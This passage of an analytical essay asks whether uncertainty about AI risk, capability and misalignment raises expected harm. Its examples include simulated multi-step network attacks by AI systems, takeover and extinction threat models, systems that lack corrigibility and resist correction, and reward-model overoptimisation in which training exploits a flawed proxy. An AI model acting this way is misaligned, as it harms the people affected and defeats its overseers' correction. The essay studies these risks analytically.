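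Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, gave the essay a third prize in a 2023 contest, but noted that its judges don't endorse every argument in the winning entries. Bates is right that multiplying several uncertain and roughly independent probabilities gives a skewed distribution, in which most of the products are smaller than the product of the averages and a few are much larger. He is also right that it could be valuable to find out which kind of world we are in. Suppose a catastrophe would do a harm of 100, its chance is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, and a precaution that costs 5 would prevent it. Without further research, the precaution is worth buying. If research can reveal the true chance, we would buy it only at 19% and accept an expected harm of 1 otherwise, so the average of cost plus expected harm falls from 5 to 3.

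The headline figure of 1.6% is too low as an estimate of the overall chance of catastrophe. By Bates's count, 5% of the possible worlds have a risk of at least 50%, and those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points. In an online discussion of the essay, Bates gave the ordinary mean of the products as about 9.6%.

Bates explains the low figure by saying that high and low draws don't cancel out, since a 100% draw can't make up for a 10% draw in the same chain. That is true of most single chains but not of their mean. If a chain has two steps, each equally likely to be 10% or 100%, the four equally likely products are 1%, 10%, 10% and 100%. Three of them are below 30%, but the mean of all four is 30.25%, the square of the 55% average for each step.

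The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no other civilisations when rough estimates suggest there should be many. If civilisations arise independently and we should expect five in our galaxy, the chance of finding none is e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. If the expected number is equally likely to be 0 or 10, its average is still 5, but the chance of finding none is 50%. Uncertainty raises the chance of an empty galaxy because that chance is a convex function of the expected number. In the AI case, the uncertain quantity is already the probability of the event we care about, so the overall probability is its average, and uncertainty around that average doesn't change it.

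### Which average to use

Bates preferred the geometric mean of odds but accepted that there are reasonable arguments for other averages. Readers of the essay objected that using the geometric mean leads to bad bets. Suppose an event is equally likely to have a chance of 1% or 50%. It will happen 25.5% of the time, but the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to only 9.1%. A bet that costs $1 and pays $5 if the event happens gains 27.5 cents on average, but someone who relied on the 9.1% would turn it down.

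The geometric mean of odds is useful for combining several people's forecasts. If everyone receives the same new evidence, each person's odds change by the same factor, and so does the geometric mean. Its supporters also cite two large comparisons in which it beat the ordinary mean on real forecasts. But it turns many opinions into one probability, which then determines expected harm. Bates applied it to random mixtures of answers, and most of those mixtures match no respondent's views.

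The mixing matters because people who are optimistic about one step tend to be optimistic about others. Figures Bates gave in the same discussion show the effect.

| How the six answers are combined | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers drawn from different people | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Mixing the answers makes the steps independent and nearly halves the mean. Bates tested the correlations between answers and judged them too weak to change the conclusion. They may be too weak to change the claim that most of the distribution lies at low risks, but they do change the mean. If the 42 respondents deserve equal trust, their step-by-step answers imply about a 17% chance of catastrophe, close to Bates's starting figure.

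Even the 2.3% is suspect. The survey also asked for the overall risk directly, and the geometric mean of odds for those answers is 23.2%, ten times as high. Many respondents must have given answers to the steps that multiply to much less than the risk they believe in. One explanation is that people find it hard to assume that all the earlier steps have happened, and so keep giving middling probabilities. The geometric mean is also sensitive to a few extreme answers. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, it rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

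### Turning the model upside down

Carlsmith's model lists what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, while other writers list what must go right to prevent one. One online commenter argued that uncertainty about the factors lowers both the mean and the median risk in models like Carlsmith's, by Jensen's inequality, and raises both in models of the other kind.

This is right about the median. Suppose humanity survives only if six things all go right, and each has a probability that is independently 20% or 80%, with equal chance. The median risk is then 99.6%, up from 98.4% if all six probabilities are known to be 50%. But the mean risk stays at 98.4%, just as it stayed at 1.6% in the original version. If the six probabilities are instead all 20% or all 80%, the mean chance of survival rises to 13.1% and the mean risk falls to 86.9%. Shared uncertainty therefore raises the mean risk when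 catastrophe requires every step to go wrong, and lowers it when survival requires every step to go right.

The wording of a reversed model can hide its structure. The commenter was replying to an argument that catastrophe is inevitable unless at least one of several things happens, and took the probability of avoiding catastrophe to be the sum of their probabilities. That is correct if no two of them can happen together. But catastrophe requires all of them to fail, so if they are independent, its probability is the product of their chances of failure, and the model behaves like Carlsmith's.

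### Risks that repeat every year

Surviving a long period also requires avoiding catastrophe in every year of it. Suppose we know that a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year. The chance of surviving a century is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Now suppose the yearly chance is fixed but equally likely to be 0% or 2%. Its average is still 1%, but the chance of surviving a century is now 57%, the average of 100% and 13%.

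| Yearly risk | Survive 1 year | Survive 10 years | Survive 100 years | Survive 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, known | 99% | 90.4% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0 or 2%, the same every year | 99% | 90.9% | 57% | 50% |
| 0 or 2%, drawn afresh each year | 99% | 90.4% | 37% | 0.7% |

Uncertainty about a lasting risk lowers expected harm. The chance of surviving n years at a yearly risk of h is (1 − h)ⁿ, which is convex in h when n is more than 1, so the chance of catastrophe is concave in h. If h averages 1%, a spread in h can reduce the chance of catastrophe over a century from 63% to 43%. The effect disappears if each year's risk is independent of the last, because the yearly survival chances then multiply as if each were known to be 99%.

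Surviving the century is also evidence that the yearly risk is lower than first estimated. In the second row, the probability that it is 2% falls from 50% to 12% by the end of the century, and the estimated risk for the next year falls from 1% to 0.23%. The yearly risk itself hasn't changed, but people would probably not have survived the century if it were 2%.

The long-run difference can be extreme when the possible risks are spread more smoothly. For a constant risk of m per year, Growiec and Prettner give the expected survival time as 1/m, which is 100 years if m is 1%. If m instead follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1%, the chance of surviving t years is 1/(1 + 0.01t). This chance is 50% after a century and 9% after a millennium, compared with 0.005% after a millennium if the risk is known to be 1%. Extinction is still certain eventually, but the expected survival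 time is infinite.

These results depend on holding the average *yearly* risk fixed. A p(doom) for the whole century already includes the effect of repeating the risk each year, so uncertainty about that figure does not change the overall risk if its average stays the same.

Whether AI poses a repeated risk is disputed. Growiec and Prettner distinguish extinction soon after an AI takeover from extinction that comes later, for example when a system meets new circumstances or the side effects of its actions build up. The early danger is close to a single gamble, so uncertainty about its probability does not change the expected harm. The later danger recurs each year, so uncertainty about its annual probability lowers the expected harm.

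The same uncertainty can make precautions less valuable. If the yearly risk is known to be 1%, a measure that halves it raises the chance of surviving a century from 37% to 61%. If the risk is equally likely to be 0 or 2%, halving it raises the chance from 57% to 68%, because there is a 50% chance that the risk was already 0.

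## Whether AI harm is convex in capability

People who give a high p(doom) often expect AI systems to become much more capable, and think that more capable systems will do more harm. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, Grey and Segerie (2025) draw risk as a curve that rises with capability, though they say the curve is only illustrative. For uncertainty about capability to raise expected harm, the curve must also get steeper, so that each further unit of capability adds more harm than the one before.

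Most of the evidence is about what AI systems can do in tests, and even if measured ability follows a convex curve, actual harm may not.

### Attacks with many steps

The simplest reason to expect convexity is that many serious harms require a long series of steps. Suppose an attack on a computer network has 32 steps and fails if any step fails. If an AI system gets each step right with probability p, it completes the attack with probability p³².

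A system that is 90% reliable at each step completes a 32-step task 3% of the time, if every step must succeed. If its reliability is instead equally likely to be 85% or 95%, it succeeds either 0.6% or 19% of the time, an average of 10%. The uncertainty almost triples the chance of success, even though average reliability is the same. Raising reliability from 85% to 90% adds 3 percentage points to that chance, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds 16, because improving one step helps more when the other steps are more likely to succeed.

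Uncertainty raises the average chance of success only if it is about the system as a whole. If each step's reliability were independently 85% or 95%, the average chance of success would stay at 3%, just as independent uncertainty about Carlsmith's premises leaves the average p(doom) unchanged.

The result also depends on what happens after a failure and on what counts as harm.

| What we count | Reliability known to be 90% | Reliability equally likely to be 85% or 95% |
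|---|---|---|
| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 3% | 10% |
| The same, with one retry allowed at each step | 72% | 70% |
| Average number of successes in 100 attempts | 3.4 | 10.0 |
| Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts | 97% | 71% |

A single retry at each step raises per-step reliability from 90% to 99%, and on that part of the curve uncertainty slightly lowers the chance of success. The last two rows both assume 100 attempts. If the attacker tries 100 different companies and each success does separate damage, uncertainty almost triples expected harm. But if the attacker tries one company 100 times and the first success does all the damage, uncertainty lowers expected harm by about a quarter.

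The unit matters here too. Engineers often describe progress as halving a failure rate, so a forecaster might think a system is equally likely to fail twice as often or half as often as expected. The table applies this uncertainty to the 32-step attack, without retries.

| Failure rate per step | Chance of success if the rate is certain | Average chance if the rate may halve or double |
|---|---|---|
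| 10% | 3% | 10% |
| 5% | 19% | 24% |
| 2% | 52% | 50% |
| 1% | 72% | 69% |

In this unit, the curve stops being convex when the failure rate falls to 1 in 32, at which point the attack succeeds 36% of the time. Uncertainty about capability therefore raises the expected number of successful attacks while long attacks usually fail and lowers it once they usually succeed.

### A simulated network attack

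The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI systems, built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from first exploring the network to taking it over. The institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026), it reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first AI system to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best system, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In the institute's follow-up, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

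If all 32 steps were equally hard, a 30% success rate would imply a failure rate of 3.7% per step, and a 60% success rate would imply 1.6%, so the newer version would be a little over twice as reliable at each step. The same uncertainty as before, in which the failure rate may halve or double, raises the expected success rate from 30% to 32% in the first case and lowers it from 60% to 57% in the second. The best systems in these tests were already near or past the point where the curve for this simulation stops being convex.

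The steps probably aren't equally hard. A system that failed 3.7% of the time at every step, and stopped at its first failure, would complete 18 steps on average. Mythos Preview completed 22, probably because most of the steps are easy and a few stop nearly every system. Even if only four steps were hard, the curve would stop being convex at a success rate of 32%, close to the 36% for 32 equally hard steps.

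Each test has its own curve, and a harder test can still be on the convex part after an easier one has flattened. No system had completed the institute's second simulation until the newer Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. Total harm would follow the sum of many such curves, so its shape depends on how much damage the harder attacks would do and how many of them AI systems still can't carry out.

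These results measure ability on simulated networks that had no active defenders, where the attacker already had access and nothing penalised actions that would trigger alarms on a real network. A system could therefore retry after a mistake. On a defended network a failed step may end the attack, which would make the curve more like the one for the chain without retries. The institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems and that its tests can't show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

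The institute also measures the length, in hours of expert work, of the cybersecurity tasks that systems complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Both systems succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks, which take an expert up to 12 hours, so the test can no longer measure the limit of their ability.

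Because growth compounds, task length is convex in the speed of progress. Suppose the two estimates of the doubling time are equally likely to hold for the next two years. Task length would then grow 8-fold or 34-fold, for an average of 21-fold, while growth at the average of the two speeds would be 17-fold. This is little evidence about how harm grows with task length, because nobody has shown that an AI system able to do 20 hours of expert work does twice the harm of one able to do 10.

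### More incidents and larger ones

Capability could also make harm convex by raising both the number of incidents and their size. Carpenter and colleagues borrow a model from insurance in which the total loss over a period is the sum of a random number of separate losses, each of random size. If number and size are independent, the expected total is the average number times the average size. If both averages are proportional to capability, doubling capability quadruples the expected loss, as in the squared rule. But nobody has measured how the number or size of incidents changes with AI capability.

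*Cognitive Debt* relies on the same mechanism. Its measure of reliance on AI, cognitive leverage, is a ratio. The numerator is the stock of work that people produced with AI and couldn't check or reproduce themselves, and the denominator is their ability to reason without AI. Let Ω be this ratio, Π(Ω) the probability of a crisis and Λ(Ω) the loss if one happens. The expected loss is ΠΛ, and its curvature is

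Π″Λ + 2Π′Λ′ + ΠΛ″.

The middle term is positive because higher leverage makes a crisis more likely and increases the losses it causes. Near the threshold where losses begin, Λ is still close to zero, so the first term hardly matters and the expected loss is convex.

The paper's appendix extends the claim to every level of leverage, but this doesn't follow. The model assumes that the probability of a crisis is convex in leverage everywhere and also that it approaches 1 as leverage grows. No rising curve can do both, for the same reason that harm with a ceiling can't be convex throughout. Where the probability is concave, the first term is negative, and far above the threshold it can outweigh the others. Capability affects the expected loss only through people's reliance on AI, and the shape of that link is unknown.

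Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that the danger comes from combinations of capability, autonomy, access to outside systems, persistence and weak safeguards. If three of these grew in proportion to capability, and harm were proportional to their product, harm would rise with the cube of capability. They reject such a product as a universal rule because it makes harm zero whenever one factor is zero, yet a person can do severe damage with a system that has little autonomy. They instead sketch a smooth score that has a term for each pair of factors and can climb steeply without a sudden jump. The score describes a possible mechanism, not a measured curve.

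### Harm that falls before it rises

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a different relationship, in which harm at first falls as capability increases, then rises to a catastrophe. A designer's preferences are too complex to write down in full, so the agent pursues an approximate objective that scores outcomes.

The model measures success against two baselines. The first is the best result the designer can expect from behaviour that uses no information about the world or the designer's wishes, such as that of a robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which falls over and does nothing useful or dangerous. The second is the best result the designer can expect from an agent that understands the world perfectly but pursues an objective unrelated to the designer's. That agent would rearrange the world for arbitrary ends. Marklund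 and colleagues assume the second result is far worse than the first. They define a catastrophe as any result below a threshold between the two.

They prove that a fully capable agent can stay above the threshold only if its objective carries enough information about the designer's preferences. The minimum number of bits is

d / p.

Here p is the highest average chance, over all outcomes, that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried. The factor d grows as the threshold rises above the second baseline. If the threshold is 0.5 and the second baseline, adjusted for its spread, is 0.001, d is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the objective needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte.

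Half a gigabyte is small by the standards of modern AI training, so the size of these factors matters. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a single outcome might take terabytes to describe and that a safe objective might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Their theorem assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. A second theorem lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of outcomes but not between them. The minimum then depends on how likely the agent is to reach a given group, and reaching a group may be much easier than reaching a given outcome.

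A third theorem, Goldilocks' Law, covers agents with limited capability. For any amount of information, however small, there is an objective and a level of constraint with which the agent does better than the first baseline. The constraint keeps the agent's behaviour close to a random choice among the policies that look best before anything is known. The theorem assumes that some of these policies turn out better than others. The two results combine into one curve most naturally when all policies look equally good at the start, because otherwise the constrained agent never uses the policies that look worse.

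When they do join, harm starts at the first baseline, falls as the agent becomes moderately capable, then rises to catastrophe. Near the lowest point, uncertainty about capability raises expected harm, because any departure from the best level makes things worse. This holds whether capability is measured in hours, doublings or any other unit, since changing the unit doesn't change which level is best. A developer who aims for the most useful safe level of capability has good reason to dislike uncertainty about how capable a system will be.

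The argument for convexity fails far above that level, because rewards in the model lie between −1 and 1, so harm has a ceiling and must level off as optimisation continues. The theorems don't show where the curve bends between the lowest point and the catastrophe. They also assume that the designer fixes the objective in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest that updating the objective while the agent works, and letting it ask the designer about doubtful cases, might avoid the problem.

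### Failures of more powerful systems

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that safety measures could make AI more dangerous by postponing the first serious failure until systems are more powerful. They compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk helps her climb higher, so she falls further. They assume that a failure is certain, defining a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They also assume that safety measures raise the expected power of the first system to fail. Their "Getting Worse" premise is that the higher this expected power is, the worse we should expect things to go.

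The premise "Getting Worse" does not imply convexity, because it would hold even if each increase in power added the same amount of harm. In its careful form, the premise is that ranking actions by expected power gives the same order as ranking them by expected badness. If this held for every possible gamble, two gambles with the same average power would be equally bad, so harm would be linear in power. Uncertainty about power would then have no effect on expected harm, as long as the average stayed the same.

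Convex harm can make the premise false. Suppose that without a safety measure the first failure happens at a power of 0 or 10, with equal chances, and that with the measure it happens at 6 for certain. The measure raises average power from 5 to 6, but under the squared rule it lowers expected harm from 50 to 36, because it rules out the failure at 10. Cappelen and colleagues need their premise to hold only for the choices people actually face, and a measure that raises average power without making failures more predictable would still raise expected harm. But someone who believes harm is strongly convex has a reason to value safety measures that narrow the range of power at which failures happen, even if those measures delay failures.

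Cappelen and colleagues also think that causing harm is easy. They argue that safety requires fine control, while "the random exertion of powerful causal capacities" does a lot of damage. In the model of Marklund and colleagues, random behaviour is safe and catastrophe requires great competence. They give the example of a superintelligent coding agent at an electricity company, which would probably cause only minor problems if it acted at random, because getting a change to the software accepted takes considerable skill. If harm requires a long series of correct steps, it should stay near zero at first and then climb steeply as reliability improves. This argument for convexity doesn't apply if harm requires only raw power.

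### Persuasion and biology

The clearest evidence of a curve that flattens comes from persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, had 24 language models of different sizes write messages on American political issues and measured how far the messages moved readers' attitudes. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Larger models did better mostly because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic, which the best models already did almost perfectly.

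In this study, capability is measured by model size, and persuasiveness by the shift in stated opinion after one message. If persuasiveness rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in size, it is concave in size. Suppose one model is certain to be 10 times as large as a reference model, and another is equally likely to be the same size as the reference or 19 times as large. The second model's average advantage in persuasiveness over the reference is then 36% smaller than the first's. The same relationship is linear if capability is measured in tenfold increases in size.

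Increasing a model's size is also only one way to make it more persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from the AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donations are evidence of changed behaviour, which is closer to realised harm than a shift in stated opinion. The result also shows that AI can be more persuasive than the best human persuaders. But a comparison with people gives only one point on the curve, so it doesn't show whether the next improvement will add more or less than the last.

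In biology, the best evidence comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The trial gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that stand in for the work of producing a virus, and let about half of them use AI systems. Its primary result was null. Four participants with AI (5.2%) completed the whole workflow, compared with five without it (6.6%).

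With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The pooled estimate for a typical task was an improvement of about 1.4 times, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. If that estimate were right, and a project needed three such tasks in a row, the combined improvement would be 2.7 times. A real improvement on each task can therefore be hard to detect in the success rate for the whole project while success is rare, but have a larger effect on it later.

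The trial compares two levels of capability, no AI and the systems of mid-2025, and two points can't show whether a curve is convex. Carpenter and colleagues describe an earlier exercise by the research organisation RAND, in which teams of researchers played malicious groups planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to whether their plans were viable. Both results suggest that harm rose very little with capability up to the systems tested, which is consistent with a convex curve that starts rising later and with a curve that never rises. Neither study tested later systems, which are considerably more capable.

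### Slow adoption and active defence

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to spread gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI's performance on tests is a poor guide to its effects on the world. New methods lead first to products, then to early use, and only later to wide adoption, which happens as fast as people and institutions change. Narayanan and Kapoor also think the best defences against misuse lie outside the AI system. Email filters and browsers, for example, can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it.

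Such limits could make harm concave even when ability is convex. Suppose a criminal group can process the proceeds of at most 20 attacks a year, however many its AI system can carry out. If the system is certain to manage 20, the group profits from 20. If it is equally likely to manage 10 or 30, the group profits from 10 or 20, an average of 15. With this limit, uncertainty about how many attacks the system can carry out can lower the average but not raise it.

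Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The 2026 donation result is evidence against the broader idea that skilled humans are already near the limit of persuasion. It doesn't refute the prediction, because giving to charity isn't necessarily against a person's interests.

The effect of defences depends on whether they respond to capability. Suppose defenders have a 5% chance of stopping the 32-step attack at each step, whatever system carries it out. A system that would otherwise succeed 60% of the time then succeeds 12% of the time. This defence multiplies every success rate by 0.19, which lowers the curve without changing its shape. Replacing a per-step reliability of 90% with an even chance of 85% or 95% still almost triples the chance of success, from 0.7% to 1.9%.

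Now suppose defenders try harder against more capable attackers, so that their chance of stopping an attacker at each step is 2% if reliability is 85%, 5% if it is 90% and 8% if it is 95%. The same uncertainty then raises the attacker's average chance of success only from 0.67% to 0.82%. A slightly stronger response would remove the convexity. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is therefore compatible with convex ability, as long as defenders adapt quickly enough.

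Some defenders use the same AI systems as attackers. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it also launched an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. Suppose harm is zero while defence keeps up with attack and equals the gap between them once attack pulls ahead. Harm is then a convex function of the gap. If attack and defence are both certain to be at 10, there is no harm. If defence stays at 10 but attack is equally likely to be at 8 or 12, harm is 0 or 2, an average of 1. But if defence always moves with attack, the gap stays at zero and uncertainty about capability doesn't raise expected harm.

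The relevant uncertainty here is about the difference between attack and defence, and it could be large even if people forecast AI capability accurately. Hospitals and small firms may take years to install fixes that a large software company installs in days. Their defences would lag, and a sudden improvement in attack would do more harm than an equally sudden delay would prevent.

### Convex benefits

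The argument about chains of steps also applies to useful work. A research project with 32 steps that must all go right has the same curve as a 32-step attack.

Suppose a completed attack does harm worth 100 and a completed project brings benefits worth 120. With one attempt at each, the expected net benefit is 0.7 if reliability is known to be 90%, and 2.0 if it is equally likely to be 85% or 95%. The uncertainty raises expected harm from 3.4 to 10, but it raises expected benefits by more. If the project were worth only 80, the same uncertainty would increase the expected net loss from 0.7 to 2.0. When harms and benefits follow the same curve, uncertainty multiplies both by the same factor, which widens the gap between them. Someone who thinks the benefits of AI exceed its harms could therefore cite convexity as a reason to welcome uncertainty about capability.

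To use convexity as a reason for caution, we therefore need to know that harms are more convex than benefits. One reason to think they are is that extra consumption is worth less to richer people, so benefits are less convex when measured in well-being than in output. If AI is equally likely to triple everyone's consumption or to cut it to a third, average consumption rises by 67%, but if well-being is the logarithm of consumption, average well-being doesn't change. Similarly, if output grows exponentially with capability, it is convex in capability, but well-being measured this way rises linearly.

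Useful work can often tolerate mistakes, because a researcher can repeat a failed experiment and a programmer can test code before using it. Benefits may therefore appear and level off at lower levels of capability than harms that require an unbroken series of successful steps. Where benefits have levelled off and harms are still accelerating, uncertainty about capability raises expected harm and lowers expected benefits. At lower levels of capability, where both are rare, benefits may be the more convex of the two.

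People can also choose which systems to use. Suppose a new system is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to society. Releasing it without testing is worth 0 on average. If a test reveals its true value first, society can release it only when it is beneficial, and the average rises to 5. If the possible values were +20 and −20, the average with testing would be 10. Greater uncertainty therefore raises the expected value when such a test is available, because society can avoid the losses.

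This advantage depends on discovering the harm before it happens and being able to refuse. A test without active defenders, such as the AI Security Institute's simulation, may reveal a system's capabilities but not what it will do after release. If the harm appears only after release and is permanent, society's expected outcome is the average of +20 and −20, which is 0, and the option to refuse has no value.

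Cappelen and colleagues consider a similar trade-off in aviation. Maintenance checklists may have helped make larger aircraft possible, and larger aircraft have worse crashes, but most people think mass air travel is worth the occasional crash. They add that the argument against safety measures would be stronger if a single vehicle could carry millions of people. Comparing aviation with AI therefore requires estimating how fast the worst failures grow relative to the benefits, and nobody has yet measured both for AI over the same range of capability.

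## Whether AI harm is convex in misalignment

Capability limits how much damage an AI system could do, and misalignment affects how much of that damage it does. If capability stays fixed, uncertainty about misalignment is guaranteed to raise expected harm only if harm is convex in misalignment. Writers on AI alignment disagree about whether it is, though they rarely put it in these terms. Their views imply three different damage curves.

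In the table, misalignment (m) runs from 0 to 10 on an arbitrary scale, and harm runs from 0 to 100. On the convex curve, harm is the square of m. On the concave curve, harm is 100(1 − e^(−m)), so a misalignment of 1 causes 63% of the worst possible harm. On the threshold curve, harm is 0 up to a misalignment of 5 and 100 beyond it.

| Misalignment | Convex | Concave | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
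| Certain to be 4 | 16 | 98 | 0 |
| Equally likely to be 0 or 8 | 32 | 50 | 50 |
| Certain to be 6 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| Equally likely to be 2 or 10 | 52 | 93 | 50 |

Uncertainty raises expected harm on the convex curve and lowers it on the concave one. In the second row, uncertainty halves expected harm on the concave curve, because the gamble includes an even chance of perfect alignment and a misalignment of 4 is already nearly as bad as one of 8. On the threshold curve, as with any step function, the effect depends on whether the average misalignment is above or below the threshold.

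### Small errors that cost little and small errors that cost everything

One argument for convexity is that if harm is lowest at perfect alignment and changes smoothly around it, the harm curve must be flat at that point. The harm from a small error then grows roughly with the square of the error.

Suppose an AI system divides a budget between health and education. People value the two equally, and their well-being is proportional to the square root of the product of the two amounts. The best split is 50/50. A 60/40 split loses 2% of the possible well-being, 70/30 loses 8%, 80/20 loses 20% and 100/0 loses all of it. The loss is convex in the size of the error, so an even chance of a 50/50 or a 70/30 split loses 4% on average, twice as much as a guaranteed 60/40 split.

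Yudkowsky defended the opposite view in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, claiming that any future not shaped by a goal system that reliably inherits human morals in detail "will contain almost nothing of worth". A system whose objective omits education spends nothing on it, and in this example all well-being is lost.

Even a slight misjudgement can have this result if the system's objective treats the two goods as interchangeable. If the system adds up the spending, counting each dollar of health as 0.51 and each dollar of education as 0.49, it spends everything on health. The smallest error then raises the loss from zero to its maximum of 100%, which makes this the extreme form of the concave curve.

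For intermediate cases, let the ratio of the system's spending on the two goods be the ratio of its weights raised to a power s. If s is 1, the system spends in proportion to its weights, as in the first example. The larger s is, the more readily the system gives up one good for the other.

| Weights on health and education | Loss if s = 1 | Loss if s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0% | 0% |
| 60/40 | 2% | 74% |
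| 70/30 | 8% | 97% |
| Equally likely to be 50/50 or 70/30 | 4% | 49% |

The same uncertainty about the weights doubles the expected loss in one column and cuts it by a third in the other. So the disagreement over fragility is partly about how readily an AI system would give up one valuable thing to get a little more of another.

The answer also depends on what counts as a small error. *On the fragility of values*, a reply to this line of thought, considers a system that maximises U + W, where U is the correct objective and W is a small mistaken addition. If W always lies between 0 and 1, the system's choice can be at most 1 unit worse by U than the best choice, because W can never make up for a larger loss. The reply concludes that values are fairly robust once someone has spelled them out, and fragile only while someone is defining them. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim, because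 forgetting education is a small error if we count missing items but a very large one if we measure how far the objective has moved from U. One commenter added that something missing from the objective may still be produced in large quantities, as carbon dioxide is today.

### Errors that correct themselves

The third curve comes from alignment researcher Paul Christiano's work on *corrigibility*, a system's disposition to accept correction and help its overseers correct it. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes his reasoning. An ordinary agent prefers to build successors that share its own preferences, so if it starts with a distorted version of its overseer's preferences, the distortion will persist or grow. A corrigible agent prefers to build successors that share the *overseer's* preferences, even if its own are slightly wrong. Errors should therefore shrink from one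 generation to the next, provided the first system is corrigible enough.

A simple model shows how this produces a threshold. Each generation squares the error, which is measured so that 1 is the largest error that doesn't grow. After five generations, an initial error of 0.9 shrinks to 0.03 and one of 1.1 grows to 21. The final error is the 32nd power of the initial error, which is convex, so uncertainty about the initial error raises the expected final error. But if harm has a ceiling, the curve of harm against initial error approaches a step at 1 as the generations pass, like the threshold curve in the first table.

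*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* objects to the image of a basin in which errors roll downhill to the right answer. It describes the idea as an abstract way of talking about engineers who test a system, understand its faults and design fixes. Corrigibility matters because a system without it generally has an incentive to interfere with this work. On this account, where the threshold lies depends on the engineers as well as the system, since a cooperative system doesn't help if nobody can find the fault.

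### Optimising an imperfect reward

These arguments describe possible curves, but few experiments measure anything like one. The closest are based on how developers train chat systems. Developers collect people's judgements about which of two answers is better, train a *reward model* to predict those judgements, and optimise the chat system to score well on it. Because the reward model is imperfect, optimising too hard against it eventually makes the answers worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

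Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores "gold". They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its judgements, then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

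They used two methods of optimisation. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the starting model and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. With d as the distance from the starting model, the gold scores fit

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α and β are positive constants that depend on the method and the proxy. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The second formula can't be right very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

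For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising roughly in proportion to d. The table uses α = 1 and β = 0.2, with the proxy score assumed equal to d.

| Distance d | Proxy score | Gold score | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.0 | 5.0 |

The shortfall here is 0.2d², the squared rule again. An even chance of stopping at 2 or 4 gives an average shortfall of 2.0, compared with 1.8 for a certain 3. More generally, if the proxy's score is ad, the shortfall is

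best-of-n: (a − α)d + βd²

reinforcement learning: (a − α)d + βd log d

The curvature is 2β in the first case and β/d in the second, so both curves are convex in d. This assumes the proxy's score is linear in d, which is only roughly right. Gao and colleagues couldn't find a satisfactory formula for that score. But the gold score is concave in d, so the loss of gold score is convex in d regardless of the proxy's score.

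The two terms have different causes. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimisation would partly select for answers with high noise, and the gold score would rise by a fixed fraction of any rise in the proxy score. The shortfall would then be proportional to the proxy score, with no curvature. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term, which makes the shortfall convex, mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

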